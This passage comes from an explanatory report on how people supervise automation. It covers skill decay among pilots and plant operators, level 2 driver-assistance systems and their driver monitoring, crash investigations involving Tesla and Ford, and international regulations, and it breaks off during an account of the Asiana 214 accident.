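| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
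| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Most still knew how to work the beacon equipment, but they made errors because they did not keep checking the chart and working out what had to happen next. Four read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, but one set it off 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling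 instrument readings did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few faults.

This evidence is valuable because the participants were working professionals, but it does not prove that their skills had decayed, since nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had once had considerable practice at beacon navigation, which makes decay likely, but this is based on their memories rather than test scores. The experimenters had also told the copilot not to point out problems, which a real copilot would do.

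Manual skills may also have held up better than cognitive skills partly because the pilots used them more. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, but none practised navigating by beacon. The 1971 experiment gives a fairer comparison because both kinds of skill went unused for the same four months.

Manual skill does decline to some extent. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots with different amounts of practice and training fly a 45-minute approach and landing using basic instruments. Practice and training significantly affected how well they flew. An experiment with 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate decline of this kind.

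Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots' cognitive skills depend on what they do while the automation is flying. Crews are supposed to back up the computer, for example by making their own rough calculation of when to start descending. A pilot who does this gets regular practice without switching the automation off. About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76).

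With 16 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause is also uncertain, because pilots whose minds wander may have let their skills slip over the years or may have been paying less attention that day.

### How fast skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel et al., 2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on how well people retain skills that involve some movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06 for each month without practice. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

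An operator who returns after a long break may therefore work at nearly her old pace while making more mistakes. This is dangerous because she and her supervisor may take her speed as a sign that she still knows the job.

An earlier meta-analysis of 53 articles by Arthur and colleagues (1998) found skill losses of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. Skill at physical tasks declined less than skill at cognitive ones, as it did for pilots. Casner's explanation to Inside Science was that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think about the situation.

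These rates describe people who stopped doing a task. An operator who watches automation do the task, and sometimes does part of it herself, may lose skill more slowly. She may also start with years of experience, whereas participants in many experiments get only a few hours of training. Trainers can use the averages as a starting point for planning refresher training, but not to predict how much any one operator will forget.

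### A comparison from medicine

Colonoscopy is a useful comparison because doctors do the same examination many times with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found growths in the bowel during colonoscopies without AI, before and after AI came into routine use. TinyFish's *competence has a carrying cost* gives the result as an odds ratio of 0.69 for doctors exposed to AI, after adjustment for other factors. At that ratio, a detection rate of 30 per cent, for example, would fall to about 23 per cent.

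The study was retrospective, so nobody assigned doctors or patients to AI at random. The mix of patients, the workload or the staff may have changed over the same period. If doctors chose which patients to examine with AI, growths may also have been less common in the remaining patients. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to the software marking suspicious spots and searched less hard on days when it was off. Retesting them after several weeks without AI would help separate the two explanations, since a habit of relying on the marks should fade once they are gone. A lost skill might also recover with use, but probably more slowly.

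### Whether a free choice of level protects skill

In principle, adaptable automation lets operators stay in practice easily, because they can switch to manual whenever conditions are calm. Some will do so eagerly. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. The operators may have been bored, but Bainbridge notes that skill gives operators status and the knowledge that they could take over if necessary.

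Laboratory operators have shown less enthusiasm for full manual control, which offers the most practice. Across the five experiments in *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation*, about 95 per cent of the 154 operators had one preferred level of automation, which they used more than half the time. They strongly preferred the middle of the scale to either end, and when they switched, they usually moved only a small step.

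Middle levels of automation may still preserve the more fragile skills. An operator who lets the machine turn the valves but decides for herself what it should do keeps practising diagnosis and planning, which evidence from pilots suggests are the skills that fade faster. She gets this practice only if she thinks about each decision rather than confirming the machine's proposals out of habit.

There is some evidence that operators stay more active when they choose the level of automation themselves. In a process-control experiment with 36 participants, those with adaptable automation managed the system more actively than those whose automation changed by itself, though they did not clearly perform better. The test lasted four hours, which is too short to show whether adaptable automation protects against skill loss.

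Pilots' habits suggest that people who practise voluntarily may choose the wrong skills. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study kept practising hand-flying but not beacon navigation, so they were mostly maintaining the skill that lasts best anyway.

A long break could also affect how much people choose to automate. Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017), in *The use of adaptable automation*, took up this question by studying extended breaks from a skill together with changes in reliability. The possible danger follows from the rule that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Imagine an operator whose ratings, out of 100, change like this:

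| | Trust | Self-confidence | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In practice | 65 | 70 | Manual |
| After months without practice | 70 | 55 | Automatic |
| A year later | 70 | 45 | Automatic |

Once an operator stops doing a task by hand, her self-confidence falls, which makes her less likely to return to manual control. Each decision to keep using the automation is sensible at the time, because she has become worse at the task, but together these decisions leave her unable to take over.

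This loop is plausible, but some of its links are weaker than others. It depends on people being less inclined to automate after starting by hand, and study results conflict on whether they are. People also change automation level so rarely that a shift in confidence may not affect which level they use. To establish the loop, researchers would have to track the same operators' skill, confidence and choices for months.

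Organisations can develop a similar loop. The blog post *Skill erosion* reproduces a model from a 2023 paper in the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* in which complacency in an organisation contributes to the loss of skill among its staff. A firm that sees no errors has little reason to pay for practice. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the loss of skill became apparent when the automation was discontinued.

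### How often to practise, and what

The rates Tatel and colleagues found can be used to roughly estimate how much skill people lose between practice sessions. The table assumes that people lose skill at a constant rate, don't use it between sessions, and fully recover it at each session.

| Time between sessions | Loss of training gains in accuracy | Loss of training gains in speed |
|---|---|---|
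| 1 month | 8% | 4% |
| 3 months | 23% | 12% |
| 6 months | 46% | 23% |
| 12 months | 92% | 46% |

The 92 per cent figure is probably too high for experienced operators, but the table shows why an annual refresher may not be enough when accuracy matters and operators don't otherwise practise the task. How much loss is acceptable depends on the task. An operator who has ten minutes to look up a procedure can safely forget more of it than one who has ten seconds.

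American flying rules already set different limits for different skills. Pilots can go almost two years without flying under visual rules, but only six months under instrument rules, which are more mentally demanding. Such currency requirements, which set how recently someone must have done a task, are easy to enforce, but they count activity instead of skill, and a pilot can log hundreds of hours a year without ever working out her own position.

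Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. This helps maintain manual skills and gives operators a current picture of the plant. It is less useful for rare faults, which are unlikely to occur during those periods. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) list plant shutdown and start-up among the tasks that people may go long periods without doing, and operators cannot shut down a plant every shift to practise them.

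Simulators fill that gap, and not all need to be expensive. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that people can recognise once the readings have settled. If the operator has to spot a fault from the way readings change, the simulator has to show those changes. Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators might be good enough to maintain pilots' cognitive skills.

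Refreshers work best when people practise the task they will have to do. In two experiments with 68 people each, practising a task or demonstrating it to an examiner preserved the skill. Mentally rehearsing the task or taking a test on the procedure preserved knowledge, but the skill declined moderately. A review of complex cognitive skills in high-risk industries found that even minor refreshers slow the decay of these skills.

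A factory study tested refresher drills for sewing-machine operators during real production. After six weeks, the automation group had become slower and got fewer pieces right first time, while a group working manually had improved. A third group, which did the drills, stayed at about its original speed. Six weeks is a short time for such a difference to appear, though sewing speed may be a poor guide to skill loss in tasks such as diagnosing a fault.

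In training for fault diagnosis, the content of the sessions probably matters more than their frequency. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that no one has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and simulating unlikely events that the trainer knows about but the operators do not. A different fault each time would force operators to compare instruments and reason from what they see, which are the steps where many of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study made mistakes.

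Operators can practise planning without giving up the automation. A pilot can estimate where to start the descent before looking at the computer's answer, and a plant operator can predict the next hour's temperatures and check them later. These exercises take a minute or two and can be done on most shifts. They also give operators feedback on their own judgement, which they would not get from watching the machine produce correct answers.

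## Drivers who supervise an automated car

Car drivers rarely get refresher training, yet many now supervise automation at motorway speed. Most learned to drive manually, so they usually have the skills to take over, but it is less certain that they will be paying attention when they must do so.

### What the driver is responsible for

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same scale.

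| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and takes over when needed, whether or not the car asks |
| 3 (conditional) | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the car asks |
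| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if it has to | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The levels describe how driving tasks are divided, but each country's law determines who is to blame for a crash. At levels 0 to 2, the driver is generally responsible for how the car is driven. At level 3 and above, some of that responsibility can pass to the company behind the system. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself, but must take over when the car signals them to.

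Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are level 2 systems. They are adaptable automation because the driver decides when to switch them on and off, but they can also change the level of automation themselves. BlueCruise switches from hands-free to hands-required mode if the driver accelerates past 80 miles (129 kilometres) per hour, and Autopilot can lock out an inattentive driver for the rest of the trip.

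### The case for a human supervisor

The argument that a level 2 car is safe despite its limits runs as follows:

1. The driver watches the road while the system is on.
2. She notices when it fails to deal with a hazard.
3. She still has time to respond.
4. She responds correctly.
5. Therefore the system's failures rarely cause crashes.

A driver will catch a failure only if all four premises hold at once. If each held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she would catch 81 per cent of failures. In practice the premises are linked, since a driver who is looking at her phone will also notice the failure late and have less time to respond.

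### Whether drivers keep watching

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed 29 people driving a Volvo S90 on motorways. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but requires the driver to hold the wheel. The researchers recorded how often drivers handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did other tasks that needed their eyes and hands.

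Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which split the drivers into three groups. All three were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had more insistent warnings to hold the wheel, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

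The stronger warnings may not be to blame, because the researchers also recruited the third group by different criteria and trained it differently, emphasising the benefits of automation rather than the limits they had stressed to the other two groups. With nine or ten drivers in each group, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. At the time, the car monitored attention mainly by checking whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it detected no turning, it showed a reminder, then beeped, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

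| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Drivers with a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also triggered more warnings. As the weeks went by, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things before and after the warnings. They seem to have learned how long the system allowed them to be inattentive.

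The reminders may have encouraged this because many were false alarms. In about half of the cases that researchers could judge from the video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. These drivers learn to nudge the wheel, which they can do without looking up. The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so the study does not show how attentive drivers were during the rest of each trip.

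Steering automation seems to affect drivers differently from speed control alone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that people using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually, while people using Pilot Assist, which also steers, were more likely to. But in one of the two car models studied, drivers using adaptive cruise control looked at or picked up their phones more often than when driving manually.

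None of these studies assigned drivers to use automation at particular times, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A driver may text because lane keeping is on, or turn it on because she wants to text. The second would be a particular danger of adaptable automation, because drivers would turn it on when they were least fit to supervise it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project that addresses this question, using recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The project will also examine whether drivers turn automation on when they are getting drowsy.

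Better automation may make drivers less attentive. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a study in which drivers did considerably more activities unrelated to driving with a later system than with an earlier one from the same carmaker. The later system steered for longer without interruption. The result fits the laboratory finding that people check automation less when it seldom fails.

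Predicting which drivers will stop watching is hard. Models of reliance based on trust help only a little, because people's stated trust is only weakly related to how much they use automation. A driver's record of reminders and glances may be more useful, since it measures the behaviour directly. In the Tesla study, one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### Noticing that the car has not reacted

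Even an attentive driver may find a failure hard to recognise, because often the only sign is that the car does not brake. As she approaches a stationary lorry, she cannot tell until quite late whether the system is about to brake or has not detected the lorry. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard but expected the automation to deal with it.

The Ford system shows how experience can mislead a driver. Above 65 miles (105 kilometres) per hour, its cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford accepted more misses to avoid false alarms, because signs and bridges can register as stopped cars at long range and needless braking is also dangerous.

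The car can still slow down behind traffic it has detected moving. A driver who has watched it do this repeatedly could reasonably expect it to stop for a broken-down car as well. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

Warnings could help if the car could detect when visibility was too poor for its sensors. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD can do this. The software relies on cameras, which work less well in glare, fog and dust, so Tesla added a function meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal.

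NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Additional crashes in Tesla's records followed the same pattern, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

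Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and that a step of this kind typically precedes a recall. But NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) says it aims to assess whether FSD can detect its own degraded performance and alert the driver with enough time to respond.

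By July 2026, NHTSA was still collecting evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, states that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. It requests the intervals between the first loss of visibility, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the handover. These would show how much of the available time passes before the driver learns of the problem.

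FSD can also make an active mistake, such as driving through a red light. In October 2025, Xinhua reported that NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A driver at a junction may not notice such an error until the car is moving, which leaves her very little time to stop it.

### Five seconds at 110 kilometres per hour

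The Ford system let a driver look away for five seconds before its first alert. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 153 metres in that time.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over, and longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. The table uses that average and assumes firm braking, at 8 metres per second squared, on a dry road.

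| | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looks at a screen until the first alert | 5.0 s | 153 m |
| She looks up, understands the situation and brakes | 2.7 s | 83 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill | 3.8 s | 58 m |
| Total | 11.5 s | 294 m |

If a stationary car was less than 294 metres ahead when she looked away, braking alone would not prevent a collision, though she might still steer around it. If she had been looking at the instrument display, Ford's first alert would have been only visual, with a sound three seconds later. That delay could add another 92 metres.

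An average takeover time is too optimistic as a design target because about half of drivers may be slower. Many takeover experiments give the driver a clear request to take over, but a level 2 system may fail without one. The students tested by Inagaki and colleagues braked much later when an expected alert failed to sound.

Sometimes even an attentive driver can do little to avoid a crash. Suppose the car in front swerves to reveal a stopped vehicle two seconds, or 61 metres, ahead. A driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds has 15 metres left and would hit the vehicle at about 94 kilometres per hour unless she steered away. A driver steering by hand at the same distance would face the same problem, so a crash of this kind is not in itself evidence against automation.

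### Two fatal Ford crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The NTSB investigated both crashes. In each, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 120 kilometres per hour hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked mostly at the central screen, with three glances at the road lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 seconds.

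The camera monitoring the driver issued two alerts in that half-minute, the second one eight seconds before the crash. But even a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its five-second timer. In the final five seconds, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

In Philadelphia, the driver was travelling at about 117 kilometres per hour through roadworks with a limit of 72. She was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was probably also using her phone. A camera image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a man in the same position and had him look at a phone, the monitoring system recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

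In each case, the vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers also had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and avoid it. These crashes are therefore mainly evidence against the assumption that drivers keep watching. Noticing a hazard in time is also not always enough to prevent a crash. The driver ahead of the Ford in Philadelphia avoided the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

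The NTSB attributed the distraction in both crashes to overreliance on automation, among other causes. This inference is plausible but harder to prove than the distraction itself, because investigators could not observe how the two drivers would have behaved without BlueCruise. However, a driver steering by hand would be unlikely to keep a steady course for long while paying so little attention to the road.

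Ford responded that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Ford's claim is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the equipment could work as Ford intended and still leave too much to an inattentive driver.

### What is known about the Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car from behind. Police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash and had marked the closure with cones, flares and flashing lights. The collision seriously injured two officers in the parked car. The California Highway Patrol released dashcam footage of the impact.

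The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active. Police had not released the car's model or software version. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* states in its opening line that the car was in FSD mode, but the police post it quotes attributes that claim to the driver.

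The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on and whether it detected that the driver was asleep. If his account is true, the monitoring system failed to wake him or stop the car in time. If FSD was off, the crash would be weak evidence about supervision. Although admitting that he was asleep doesn't help him, the driver has an obvious motive to blame the software because he hit a police car.

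The evidence is stronger for a crash in Naples, Florida, two weeks earlier, in which a passenger died. Tesla reported to NHTSA that Autopilot or FSD was "Verified Engaged", according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*. This does not establish that the system caused the crash, and Tesla withheld its description of what happened and the software version as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that such redactions prevent outsiders from judging what the car or the driver did wrong.

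### What crash rates can show

Investigators study the cases where supervision failed, but not those where the driver looks up, sees a stopped car and brakes in time, which may be far more common. A fair test would compare how often people crash with and without partial automation under the same conditions.

The best such comparisons have found little benefit. IIHS (2024) reports that neither crash records nor insurance data gave much evidence that partial automation prevents collisions. One of the studies compared BMW and Nissan cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking does reduce crashes, so a carmaker that sells it together with automated steering could easily attribute the reduction to the steering.

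These results may not apply to newer systems, which steer better and monitor drivers more closely than those in the 2013 to 2019 cars studied. The study also compared cars with and without the feature, rather than miles driven with it on and off. If owners seldom used it, the comparison could have missed a benefit or a harm.

Comparing crash rates with the system on and off creates a different problem, because drivers choose when to use it. Suppose every car, automated or not, crashes once per 5 million miles on motorways and once per million miles in cities. Because drivers use the automation mostly on motorways, the crash rate would be lower with the system on, even though the automation makes no difference to safety.

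| | Motorway miles | City miles | Expected crashes | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 9 million | 1 million | 2.8 |
| Automation off | 3 million | 7 million | 7.6 |

Automated driving appears to have 63 per cent fewer crashes per mile, entirely because of where people use it. Weather, the age of the car and the driver's experience can distort the figures in the same way. Drivers may also take over just before a crash, so counting only crashes in which the system was on at impact would miss some failures. NHTSA's reporting rule therefore covers crashes in which a level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds.

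Crash counts from different carmakers are also hard to compare, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents under this rule, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most crashes. Ford's data programmes were not designed to do this, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a post on an owners' forum.

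NHTSA also found that Tesla may have under-reported the crashes under investigation because of limitations in how it labelled its data. In its July letter, the agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would at least provide the missing mileage figures needed to calculate crash rates.

### Checking where the driver is looking

A car can use steering sensors to detect that someone is touching the wheel and cameras to detect where the driver is looking. The rules programmed into the system matter as much as the camera. The table compares the Ford system with the requirements for top ratings from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme.

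| | Ford system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP, for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before a warning | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short glances away | Not added together | Detected when they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to reset the timer | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under Ford's rules, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away without ever triggering an alert. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, enough to exceed Euro NCAP's limit for repeated glances. But another warning might not have made him look up, since he had already received two.

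Good evidence shows that monitoring changes what drivers do. In the Tesla study, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent between the first and last weeks, and drivers spent less time with both hands off the wheel just after a reminder than just before it. However, the system rewarded drivers for nudging the wheel. A camera that required a sustained look at the road would reward something closer to attention, although it still could not detect whether the driver was thinking about what she saw.

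When IIHS first rated partial driving automation systems, it found that many did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road, or gave reminders that were too late or too weak. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* adds that many could be used with seat belts unfastened or other safety features switched off.

### Lockouts, limits and shared steering

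A lockout gives drivers a stronger reason to respond than a beep does, because it takes away a feature they like. Lockouts in the Tesla study fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, but four people accounted for all of them, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on within about five minutes of at least one lockout, so they evidently still wanted to use it.

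Carmakers can also restrict where a system works. Hands-free BlueCruise operates only on mapped motorways with separate entry and exit ramps, so drivers don't have to supervise it around pedestrians and traffic lights. This restriction was insufficient in Philadelphia, where the system remained available in the roadworks. Ford's speed-limit assistance was optional and let drivers set a speed up to 32 kilometres per hour above the limit. In hands-required mode, BlueCruise worked at up to 182 kilometres per hour, well above the speeds at which its emergency braking could be expected to be effective.

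Ford now requires emergency braking to be on when drivers use BlueCruise 1.4 or later, ArcaMax reports. This change would probably not have helped in either crash, because the emergency braking was already on but did not activate. According to journalist David Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have occurred with Ford's updated version.

Another approach is cooperative steering, which lets the driver make small corrections without switching the system off. People whose cars allowed this were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These were survey answers, and drivers may behave differently on the road.

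The NTSB describes a related design that follows the lane less precisely. The driver can feel its small errors, so she is less inclined to leave everything to it. Slightly less precise routine steering may improve supervision, much as varying reliability did in the gauge-monitoring experiments. The drawbacks are that the driver gets less of the convenience she paid for and that the approach does not suit hands-free systems.

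Automatic emergency braking is a backup that does not depend on the driver's attention. From September 2029, most new US cars must have emergency braking that avoids hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 100 kilometres per hour. The system must also activate at speeds up to 145 kilometres per hour, but above 100 the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB calculated that if the car in the San Antonio crash had started braking at the same distance as a car that just met the 100-kilometre requirement, it would have hit at about 63 kilometres per hour instead of 119. In one study the NTSB cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent at 119 kilometres per hour and under 1 per cent at 63.

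### What different countries require

When the NTSB reported in March 2026, the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for designing level 2 systems. The NTSB recommended both, along with mandatory recording of what the automation was doing before a crash. It cannot require these changes, but NHTSA can. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a planned step towards requiring such recordings.

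The European Union requires much more. Since 2024, new models have needed a camera-based or similar system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 all new cars have needed one. The system must also work during manual driving, so drivers cannot avoid the warnings by switching the automation off. New cars must also record the state their safety systems were in before a crash.

Many countries outside North America apply car regulations agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, requires level 2 systems to monitor the driver's engagement and issue escalating warnings. Countries that apply the regulation can approve a system before it goes on sale, whereas US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts afterwards.

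Some rules cover what a system is called. In one survey of three carmakers' customers, the share who were comfortable treating their level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the brand. Names, advertising and how well each system drives may all contribute to this difference, but a survey cannot separate their effects.

Britain's 2024 Act creates offences for marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when it is not authorised to do so. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems can do. In September it issued a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems that included driver-monitoring requirements. Accurate names should help new buyers, but even drivers who know they have to keep watching can stop. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not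 a factor in either Ford crash.

### Taking the job away from the driver

The most radical remedy is to stop asking the driver to supervise. A level 3 car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and request a takeover, so the driver no longer has to notice a failure that comes without warning. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane keeping, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. At 110 kilometres per hour, it would travel 306 metres in that time, slightly more than the total in the worked example of the distracted driver.

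Level 3 automation solves this problem only if the car detects in time that the driver must take over. The nine crashes under investigation in EA26002 suggest how hard that can be when glare blinds a system's cameras. Carmakers therefore have to make a level 3 car much better at detecting hazards, or restrict it to roads and weather it can handle reliably.

A level 3 driver also has to stay awake and able to drive. If she does not respond, the car has to stop safely without her, and stopping in a motorway lane can create the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit. She can sleep only at level 4, where the car must be able to reach a safe stop without her help. Driverless taxis already work this way on some roads, although they still rely on remote staff for some situations they cannot resolve.

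## Pilots, train and ship crews, and remote operators

Airline pilots, train drivers, ships' officers and the remote staff behind driverless taxis all supervise automation as part of their jobs. Unlike most motorists, they train for the work, have set shifts and take regular tests, but this doesn't make failures more frequent or easier to notice. Whether they can recover from a system failure depends largely on how much time they have, what information they get, how many vehicles they supervise and how often they have to act.

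| | Time to act | Information | Vehicles per person | How often she acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Seconds near the ground, often minutes in cruise | Instruments, the view outside, motion and sound | Two pilots share one aircraft | Every flight |
| Ship's officer | Usually minutes, sometimes hours | Instruments, radar, the view outside | One ship | Every watch |
| Driver of an automatic metro train | Seconds | The track ahead, cab signals | One train | Every station, but rarely to brake |
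| Remote adviser | Seconds or minutes, often with the car stopped | Slightly delayed camera images | Dozens | When a car asks |
| Remote driver | As little as a fraction of a second | Slightly delayed camera images, no sense of motion | One at a time | Rarely, if driving is a last resort |

The ship's officer has the most time to respond, but she can use it only if she knows that something is wrong. The remote adviser does not have to spot failures herself, even though she looks after the most vehicles, because the cars send her requests for advice.

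### How airline crews choose their automation

Airline pilots change which automatic functions they use during a flight. On a typical flight, the pilot takes off by hand, following the flight director while the autothrottle sets engine power. She engages the autopilot during the climb and has it follow the stored route. If a controller asks for a new heading, she dials it in and leaves the other settings unchanged. Before landing, she usually disconnects the autopilot and flies the last part by hand.

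The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives US airlines its current advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022). It recommends that airlines teach pilots which combination of automated systems suits each situation, and avoid rigid levels of automation except for "everything on" and "everything off". One pilot flies while the other monitors. The pilot flying remains responsible for the flying when the autopilot is on, and should hand over control before doing anything distracting.

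Automation modes can interact in ways that pilots do not expect. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB traced the accident to a sequence of small steps.

The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, in clear weather. They were too high, so the pilot flying, who was still training on the 777, selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. But the target altitude in the system was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it stayed on but no longer controlled speed. He believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at the 137 knots he had selected.

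The autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, but only one was. Three pilots were in the cockpit as the speed fell to about 103 knots. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

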